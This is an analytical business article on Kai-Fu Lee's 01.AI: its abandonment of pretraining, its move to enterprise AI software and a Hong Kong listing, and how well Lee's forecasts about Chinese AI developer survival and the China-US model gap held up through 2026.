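Lee's first reason was money. He told LatePost that a cluster of 5,000 or 10,000 chips would cost $200 million to $300 million a year, and that a start-up spending $500 million a year would face hard questions from investors even if it had raised over a billion. Chinese start-ups raised far less than American ones and had trouble getting chips. LatePost noted that ByteDance reportedly planned to spend $7 billion on large models in 2025, more than all the leading Chinese model start-ups had raised combined. Lee repeated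 the argument that November in a Bloomberg interview, carried in Chinese by Tencent News, saying that Chinese start-ups could hardly raise a tenth of what OpenAI could.

He also argued that scaling was slowing down. Going from one chip to ten might give the value of 9.5 chips, he said, but going from 100,000 to a million might give the value of only 300,000. By those figures, each added chip contributes on average 94% of an original chip's value in the first case and 22% in the second.

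This is the weakest part of his case. The numbers are illustrations, not measurements, and diminishing returns were part of the theory from the start. Scaling laws, the rules of thumb that relate a model's performance to the resources spent on training it, typically take the form

error ∝ computation^(−α).

If α is 0.05, ten times the computation lowers the error by about 11%, and the next 11% takes another tenfold increase. More importantly, 01.AI had trained Yi-Lightning on 2,000 chips, far below the scale at which Lee said returns collapsed. Diminishing returns for the largest models should also help a small company, because the leaders get less for their extra spending and become easier to catch. Lee was inconsistent about whether diminishing returns drove the decision. He told LatePost they were one of three reasons, but told 36Kr that the decision did not come from doubt about scaling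 laws.

Lee then argued that a start-up could benefit from a giant model without training one. A large "teacher" model can label examples for a smaller one to learn from, and it can write new training text once the smaller model has stopped improving on the text available. Lee believed that Anthropic was holding back its largest model for this purpose, though he was relying on hearsay. 01.AI could not afford to train a teacher, so Alibaba would train one and 01.AI would use it to improve small, fast models. Lee compared this to writing a mobile app without first building Android.

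Training a model on sample answers written by other models is a sound method, but 01.AI had already done this for Yi-Lightning, so it didn't need a joint laboratory to get a teacher model. The partnership also left 01.AI dependent on a company that sells its own models to businesses.

Lee said that a start-up should treat GPUs as a business expense, like computers or travel, and be able to say what each purchase would earn. 01.AI's revenue in 2024 was a little over 100 million yuan, or about $14 million. At $200 million to $300 million a year, a cluster would have cost 14 to 21 times that revenue.

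### Cheap runs and an expensive race

How could training be too expensive for a company that had just trained a well-ranked model for $3 million? That sum was about a fifth of 01.AI's annual revenue, so it could have paid for another run. Staying in the race costs much more, because a model loses its place within months and the chips have to run all year. At the price implied by Lee's own figures, $1.39 per GPU-hour, keeping 2,000 chips busy for a year costs

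2,000 × 8,760 hours × $1.39 ≈ $24 million,

or about 1.7 times the company's revenue in 2024, before paying any engineers. The larger clusters he described to LatePost work out at $30,000 to $40,000 per chip per year, roughly the price of buying an H100, so he may have been counting the purchase as well.

Lee's claim about cheap training is therefore compatible with his decision to stop, but his statements about money contradict each other. In October he said that chips and money were no obstacle, and in January he gave them among his main reasons for stopping. The export limits and the funding gap with America already existed in October.

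### DeepSeek as the "primary bet"

The second step came in March 2025, when Lee told the South China Morning Post that 01.AI had found it had to embrace DeepSeek "as our primary bet", The Decoder reported. Chinese chief executives had started asking for DeepSeek's models in late January, after the release of R1. 01.AI would now customise those models for clients in finance, gaming and law. Lee said only developers with hundreds of millions of users could justify pretraining, naming Alibaba, Google, DeepSeek and ByteDance, and he counted 01.AI among the companies that could not.

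That broke the promise Lee had made five months earlier, in October. By this standard, 01.AI could not have justified training Yi-Lightning either, because it never had an audience that large.

Lee later treated the two steps as one. In July 2026 he attributed the change of direction to the "DeepSeek moment", according to Semafor's *Chinese startup founded by AI pioneer eyes potential IPO* (2026). DeepSeek's breakthrough explains why 01.AI adopted DeepSeek's models, but it can't explain why the company broke up its training teams in mid-December 2024, before either V3 or R1 was released. Lee's January 2025 account, in which he anticipated the costs in mid-2024, fits the dates better and gives him more credit for foresight.

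01.AI's remaining model work was mostly fine-tuning and engineering. Lee said in March 2025 that knowing how to tune a model, train it by reinforcement learning (rewarding good answers) and run it fast was still valuable, and that only companies with experience building models could make them run fast. In September 2026 01.AI's public platform stopped offering model trials and developer access, according to TechNode's *Kai-Fu Lee's 01.AI secures Hangzhou state investment worth hundreds of millions* (2026). By then the company was customising DeepSeek's models, Alibaba's Qwen and Zhipu's GLM. It was also helping Kazakhstan develop AlemLLM, a Kazakh-language model, according to the technology site Zhidongxi's *融资数亿元，零一万物要搬去DeepSeek大本营了* (2026).

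### A Chinese Palantir

Lee now wanted to emulate Palantir, an American company that sells governments and large businesses software for combining their data and acting on it. In June 2026, he told the business site Huxiu that many people had enjoyed DeepSeek on their phones but found little use for it at work. He compared a language model to a brilliant new graduate who joins a company without knowing who reports to whom, which data matter, or who makes which decisions.

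Palantir's remedy is what it calls an ontology. Its engineers work at the client's site and define what the business deals with, such as customers, orders, stock and risks, then record how these are connected and what anyone may do with them. If a delivery is late, for example, a model can work out which orders will be affected and propose a change. The software then checks that the change is allowed. 01.AI built a platform called Wance on the same idea, with products for company heads, sales teams and investors. *Kai-Fu Lee stopped building AI models and started selling enterprise data infrastructure* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the business as fine-tuning open-weight models and wrapping them in data software.

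Lee sells to chief executives because, he says, they can reorganise a company, whereas a technical department buys a tool. He told Huxiu that he had met more than a hundred of them in a year, half of them outside China, and that 10% to 15% of approaches led to orders. Some customers are local governments. In Wuhan and Neijiang, 01.AI supplies a platform for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks) and promotes it to local companies. It also has a joint venture with the Thai conglomerate CP Group that uses AI on chicken farms.

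In October 2024 Lee said that 01.AI would not sell to businesses abroad because business customers around the world mostly bought from local suppliers. The company later reversed that decision, apparently successfully. By July 2026 it earned about half its revenue outside China, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal (信報) report *IPO丨AI六小虎零一萬物謀明年香港上市*.

### Orders, revenue and a listing

All the figures below come from Lee or his company. Huxiu published most of the later ones in May 2026, with the text of a speech Lee gave to staff on 01.AI's third anniversary.

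| | Yuan | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2024 | over 100 million | Lee, January 2025 |
| Revenue, first quarter of 2025 | 100 million | Lee's forecast, March 2025 |
| Orders, 2025 | about 500 million | company figure |
| Revenue, 2025 | 250 million | company figure, described as audited |
| Orders by May 2026 | over 1.5 billion | company figure |
| Orders, whole of 2026 | 1.5 to 2 billion | Lee's target, May 2026 |

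Revenue grew about two and a half times in 2025, less than Lee's March forecast suggested. Either 01.AI missed the 100 million yuan he forecast for the first quarter, or business slowed afterwards to an average of only 50 million a quarter.

The figure of 1.5 billion yuan in orders is harder to interpret. It appears in Huxiu's introduction but not in the printed speech, where Lee told staff that they had to win 1.5 to 2 billion yuan in contracts that year. If they had already won 1.5 billion by May, the target was oddly easy. In October, National Business Daily described 1.5 billion as the company's goal for 2026. Perhaps the May figure included the previous year's orders, or contracts that were not yet final.

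In the same speech, Lee said 01.AI would break even in some quarter of 2027. He recalled that outsiders had once expected the company to collapse, and that a friend had advised him to cut it to ten people and live off the cash for a decade. At the worst point, a third of the desks were empty, according to Huxiu. By July 2026 the company had about 240 employees.

Lee wants to list 01.AI in Hong Kong in 2027 and to raise money privately first. The company was unwinding its offshore holding structure to prepare, according to The Standard's *Lee Kai-fu's AI unicorn eyes HK IPO next year*. On 28 October 2026 it signed an agreement to move its headquarters to Hangzhou's Linping district, and state investors from the city and district would put in several hundred million yuan. The investment is weak evidence of what ordinary investors think 01.AI is worth, because the city also gets a headquarters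 and a base for spreading AI among local businesses, and it has agreed to help find places to use 01.AI's products.

### The objections

Huxiu had published the sharpest criticism in July, in *一个AI时代的旧神，换个马甲就能赚钱？* (2026), roughly "Can an old god of the AI age make money by changing his outfit?" The essay argued that 01.AI's main remaining asset was Lee himself. He is the company's chief salesman, one of its products is called Kaifu AI, and clients who buy because they trust him may leave when he does.

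Lee's own remarks support much of this. He told 36Kr in January 2025 that 01.AI would use his personal network, while rivals could hire 300 salespeople, and he told Huxiu that foreign governments trusted the company because he had advised them for years. His best answer is that software for chief executives can reach customers beyond his contacts, because managers in very different industries have similar problems. He said such tools already sold more easily than consulting. Lee was 65 in 2026, so investors in a listed 01.AI would want sales that did not depend on him.

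The essay also compared 01.AI with an earlier generation of Chinese AI companies, which had advanced algorithms and large clients but got stuck in long custom projects. SenseTime lost 4.3 billion yuan on revenue of 3.8 billion in 2024, and CloudWalk lost 696 million on revenue of 398 million. Lee himself had said at the Yi-Lightning launch that he wanted to avoid custom projects and charge by use. But by June 2026 he was telling Huxiu that growth might require customisation, because AI had cut the time needed to turn a demonstration into a usable product to between a day and two months.

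Lee may be right about the programming, which AI has made much faster. But an engineer still has to visit the farm or the mine, learn how it works and persuade people to change it, and those visits don't get cheaper with each new client. Lee answers that 01.AI can reuse its platform from one client to the next and that joint ventures give it a share of later income. The company has not published the figures needed to test this, such as how much of its revenue comes from repeat customers.

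The essay also raises concerns about the gap between orders and revenue. In 2025, 01.AI turned 500 million yuan of orders into 250 million yuan of revenue. That gap alone is not alarming, since a company that signs a two-year contract in July would normally record only a quarter of its value by December. The danger is that clients may be slow to accept projects or pay for them. In 2025, SenseTime was still owed more than 3.3 billion yuan on bills over three years old.

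## Lee's forecast of which Chinese developers would survive

Lee began predicting a shakeout soon after 01.AI released its first model. In late 2023, when Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, ByteDance and dozens of start-ups were developing language models, he told The Information that the Chinese sector was in its "qualifying round". Companies first had to prove that they could build a good model. Those that did would then have to increase revenue and eventually make a profit.

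By the following spring Lee was less patient. *Leading China VC Kai-Fu Lee warns an investor reckoning is coming* (Hetzner, 2024) reported his complaint at a Fortune conference in Hong Kong that too many of these companies had researchers in charge who cared only about making a great model. "That science fair phase needs to end", he said. He said investors would soon ask about revenue, growth and when a company expected to break even. He held up Huawei as an example to follow because it had taken polar codes, an obscure advance by a Turkish researcher, and put nearly all its effort into turning them into 5G equipment.

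01.AI struggled with the same questions. Lee told Rai in May 2024 that the company was nearing profitability, but ten months later it had yet to make a profit, according to The Decoder.

### Three names and no deadline

On 20 March 2025, Lee predicted that just three models would survive in China, according to Bloomberg's *AI Pioneer Sees Handful of Models Surviving US, China Shakeout* (2025). He was betting on DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance to dominate the market "ultimately", and thought the United States might have four leaders: xAI, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. TechNode added that he thought DeepSeek had the most momentum, and that investors in both countries were moving from costly foundation models to applications and infrastructure.

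Dominating a market is different from surviving in it, since three companies can dominate a market in which ten survive. As in many of his forecasts, Lee did not say when this would happen.

Lee also had a stake in this forecast. If only three developers could survive, he had been wise to withdraw 01.AI from the competition, and he now depended on two of the three, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

### Why free models should thin the field

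In May 2024, while launching his own chatbot, a free office assistant called Wanzhi, Lee said that China had not yet had its "ChatGPT moment", because no Chinese chatbot had been good enough. In March 2025 he said that DeepSeek had given China that moment.

Lee also thought DeepSeek threatened OpenAI. "The biggest nightmare for Sam Altman is that his competitor is free," he said of OpenAI's chief executive, and he claimed to have met many people who had cancelled their ChatGPT subscriptions. OpenAI reportedly spent $7 billion on operations in 2024, and Lee put DeepSeek's costs at about 2% of that, or $140 million. He called DeepSeek "infinitely lasting" because its founder could afford to keep it going, and questioned whether OpenAI's business was sustainable.

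The argument for a shakeout starts with the cost of pretraining, which is the same whether a model ends up with a thousand users or a billion. A developer normally recovers that cost by charging for the model, but nobody will pay for a model that is worse than a free one. A developer therefore needs either a lasting lead over the best free model or another source of income, such as Alibaba's cloud business or the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, and most start-ups have neither.

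Lee's forecast about OpenAI now looks wrong, and he has since changed how he talks about American AI. In an interview with Nikkei that the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng) summarised in December 2026, he compared American AI to the iPhone, which earns huge profits at high margins, and Chinese AI to Android, which spreads through low prices. A company with iPhone margins can survive alongside a cheaper competitor for a long time.

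DeepSeek also evidently expects to need far more money than Lee's description implied. In October 2026 it was raising 80 to 100 billion yuan in a round led by Tencent and the battery maker CATL, according to Euronews' *Moonshot AI eyes Hong Kong IPO after $50 billion valuation* (2026). Even the lower figure, about $12 billion, would cover more than 80 years of costs at the 2024 level Lee gave.

### The Chinese list in 2026

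Lee's list exactly matches the developers of China's top three AI apps by monthly users in March 2026: ByteDance (Doubao), Alibaba (Qwen) and DeepSeek. The figures come from the research firm QuestMobile and appear in DoNews' *阶跃星辰冲刺港股，起底第三股的底牌与悬念* (2026), a column on the start-up StepFun.

The picture was very different among software developers. OpenRouter is a marketplace where they can use many companies' models through one interface. Gordon reported that at one point in mid-July 2026, six of its ten most-used models were Chinese, from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu. Of those companies, only DeepSeek was on Lee's list. In one week that month, Chinese models accounted for 57% of the tokens that American companies used on OpenRouter. It is a single marketplace and its rankings change quickly, but large companies were making similar choices. The crypto exchange Coinbase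 halved its AI spending partly by moving employees to Moonshot's and Zhipu's models, and the coding start-up Cursor built one of its own models on Moonshot's Kimi.

The best-known Chinese release of the year, Moonshot's Kimi K3, also came from a developer outside the three. Released on 16 July, it briefly ranked first on Arena, the successor to Chatbot Arena, ahead of Anthropic's models.

Of the six tigers, two dropped out of the contest to build general models: 01.AI and Baichuan, which turned to medicine. The other four went on in different ways:

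- Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, sells models that governments and companies can run on their own machines. It listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026.
- MiniMax, which relies on consumers and foreign markets, listed a day later.
- Moonshot concentrates on the foundation model itself. It filed confidentially for a Hong Kong listing and hopes to raise $3 billion, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). Euronews put the planned date at early 2027.
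- StepFun builds its models into phones and cars, and says they run on more than 42 million devices. It released an open-weight model, Step 3.7 Flash, at the end of May, according to Zhidongxi's *曝阶跃星辰或周一启动港股IPO！估值破800亿元* (2026), and was preparing to list in July.

Meituan, best known for food delivery, also entered the field with a 1.6-trillion-parameter model that it said it had trained using only Chinese-made chips. Including Meituan, Tencent and Xiaomi, at least ten Chinese companies were developing large models in 2026, so the field had not shrunk to anywhere near three.

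Lee said that only hundreds of millions of users could justify pretraining. By that rule, he should have seen Tencent as a contender, since its WeChat app has more than a billion users.

His rule failed for the start-ups because investors were more generous than he expected. StepFun's own app was not among the ten most popular in China, yet the company raised more than 20 billion yuan, or about $3 billion, in the first five months of 2026. By the estimate Lee gave when he explained his exit, that would pay for a large cluster of chips for at least ten years. Moonshot raised more than $2 billion in May alone.

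Customers were also willing to pay for a better model when a cheaper one was available. Moonshot charged about 17 times as much per token of output as DeepSeek did for V4-Pro. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong within six months* that Moonshot's annualised revenue (a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve) reached $300 million in June, before K3 came out. Lee was right that a strong free model removes the reason to pay for a weaker one, but DeepSeek's models were no longer the strongest.

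### Valuations and profits

All this money could be delaying a shakeout. The table compares the valuations of three of the surviving tigers with their revenue. StepFun's figures are from 凤凰网's *阶跃星辰被曝最快今日提交港股IPO申请，估值最高120亿美元* (2026), and Zhipu's revenue figure is from Gordon.

| Company | Valuation in 2026 | Revenue | Valuation divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | $66 billion (September) | $106 million (2025) | about 620 |
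| Moonshot | $50 billion (October) | $300 million (annualised, June 2026) | about 170 |
| StepFun | up to $12 billion (June) | nearly 500 million yuan, or $74 million (2025) | about 160 |

The comparison is skewed in Moonshot's favor because its revenue figure is more recent and all these companies were growing fast. StepFun expected revenue of 1.2 billion yuan in 2026, which would lower its ratio to about 70. But even a ratio of 20 would be high for most businesses, and Zhipu would need revenue of $3.3 billion, 31 times its 2025 revenue, to reach that ratio at the same valuation.

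Share prices have been correspondingly unstable. By 5 June, MiniMax had lost more than half its peak value and Zhipu about a third, according to 鞭牛士's *双双大跌！智谱市值跌破6000亿港元、MiniMax跌破2000亿港元* (2026). Zhipu's market value then recovered to a peak of more than 1 trillion Hong Kong dollars ($128 billion), but after Kimi K3 came out, its shares fell 40% in two days. IT-Times' *KI-Markt im Umbruch* (2026) reported that both companies' shares dropped again in October when Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro. On 25 November, Zhipu was down more than 10% and MiniMax more than 8% during the day, according to Yicai.

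These falls are the best evidence for Lee's view. The DoNews column pointed out that developers who buy access to a model can switch to a cheaper one at almost no cost. If a rival's release can cut a company's value by 40%, investors doubt that its customers will stay. Such a company has to keep paying for new models, and it may not be able to raise the money in a bad year.

Lee has not withdrawn the forecast. In June 2026 he told Huxiu that foundation models were a war of resources that was bound to end in concentration. He may yet be right about that, but his March 2025 list of survivors left out Zhipu and Moonshot, which soon became two of the most valuable AI companies in China, each worth within about a third of DeepSeek's reported $74 billion.

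### The American list

Lee's predictions about American companies have been more accurate. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had the strongest public models at the end of 2026. xAI is harder to judge because it continued only as part of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which took it over in February 2026.

Lee left out Meta, then the main American publisher of open-weight models. Meta reorganised its AI work around a new laboratory in 2025 and stayed in the field, but it wasn't among the leaders in late 2026, so leaving it off a list of leaders was reasonable. The American forecast was also easier than the Chinese one, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were already ahead in March 2025.

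### How far behind America

Since 2024, Lee has described the gap between China and the United States in months, usually using 01.AI to represent China. In March of that year, he said his company had narrowed its gap with American developers from eight years to less than twelve months. The eight-year figure was OpenAI's age when 01.AI started. He put the gap at six months in May and five in October. *‘Chinese companies are born to make money’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes a November 2026 interview in which he estimated that Chinese open-weight models were six to twelve months behind those of the biggest American companies.

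The 2024 figures were probably too flattering, partly because Lee based the last two on Chatbot Arena. The new estimate also covers a whole country's models instead of one company's. Taken literally, the figures would mean that China lost ground over two years in which its models became far more widely used.

A gap in months is hard to pin down in any case. The usual definition is

gap = today's date − date when an American model first matched today's best Chinese model.

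The gap is smallest on the day a Chinese developer releases a new best model and then grows by a day every day until the next one. If Chinese developers released such a model every six months and were three months behind each time, estimates would range from three to nine months depending on when they were made. The formula also ignores models that companies have built but not released.

Other evidence from July 2026 suggests a somewhat smaller gap than Lee estimated. Gordon reported that Meituan's model performed as well as OpenAI's and Anthropic's February releases, which puts it about five months behind. Kimi K3 was closer still. Moonshot said only that K3 came close to Anthropic's Fable 5, so its first place on Arena probably overstated its ability. Even so, the release surprised people who follow the subject closely. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had not expected a Chinese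 model to approach America's best for at least another six months. Musk had suggested it might happen by early 2027.

Lee's range is therefore plausible but a little cautious for the best Chinese models just after a release. He made a more important concession in the same interview, that the United States was "way ahead" in making breakthroughs. A country can follow closely for years without taking the lead, especially if it learns from what the leader has shown to be possible. This fits his 2018 argument that China's strength was in implementation.

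### Profit or victory

Lee also argued in November that Americans misunderstand what Chinese AI companies want. "Chinese companies are born to make money," he said, and care less about winning a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. He pointed to ByteDance, Meituan and the online retailer Pinduoduo, whose business models outsiders had once doubted. In the Nikkei interview he said DeepSeek wanted a model that could handle 90% of uses at 5% to 10% of Anthropic's cost, and was not trying to build the very best one.

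At least one of the leading companies, Zhipu, presents itself differently. Jiang (2026), in *China's Zhipu AI defies market slump with pursuit of AGI*, described it as putting AGI ahead of quick profits. The low prices of Chinese models prove little about whether their developers put profit first, because a company may accept thin margins now to earn more later, as Pinduoduo did. Lee himself complained in 2024 that too many developers cared only about making a great model, which, if true, means that not all Chinese companies were born to make money.

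Lee also said that Chinese AI companies "are venture funded just like the American companies", and that they gave their models away because of competition with each other rather than a government plan. His explanation about competition is plausible, since DeepSeek won customers by publishing its models and its rivals had to respond. But his comparison with American companies leaves out state investment. Quiroz-Gutierrez noted that investors with government ties took part in more than 140 Chinese AI deals in 2025. The state-owned operator China Mobile invested in Moonshot, and a Shanghai state investment company invested in StepFun. 01.AI itself had signed its deal with state investors in Hangzhou two weeks before the interview appeared.

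State money doesn't show that the government directs these companies. A city may invest because it wants jobs and tax revenue, and a state fund may simply want a profit. The figure of 140 deals also doesn't show how much of the money came from the state. But an investor with aims other than profit may keep funding a company after private investors would have given up, which is a reason to expect more survivors than the three Lee predicted.

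Finally, Lee said that Chinese developers are frugal by nature and that American limits on chip exports are not the main reason they need less computing power. In May 2024 he had explained 01.AI's own efficiency by saying "necessity is the mother of invention", meaning that the company had to get as much as it could from the chips it had. Both causes probably matter, but they are difficult to separate because the limits were already in place when 01.AI, Moonshot and DeepSeek began.
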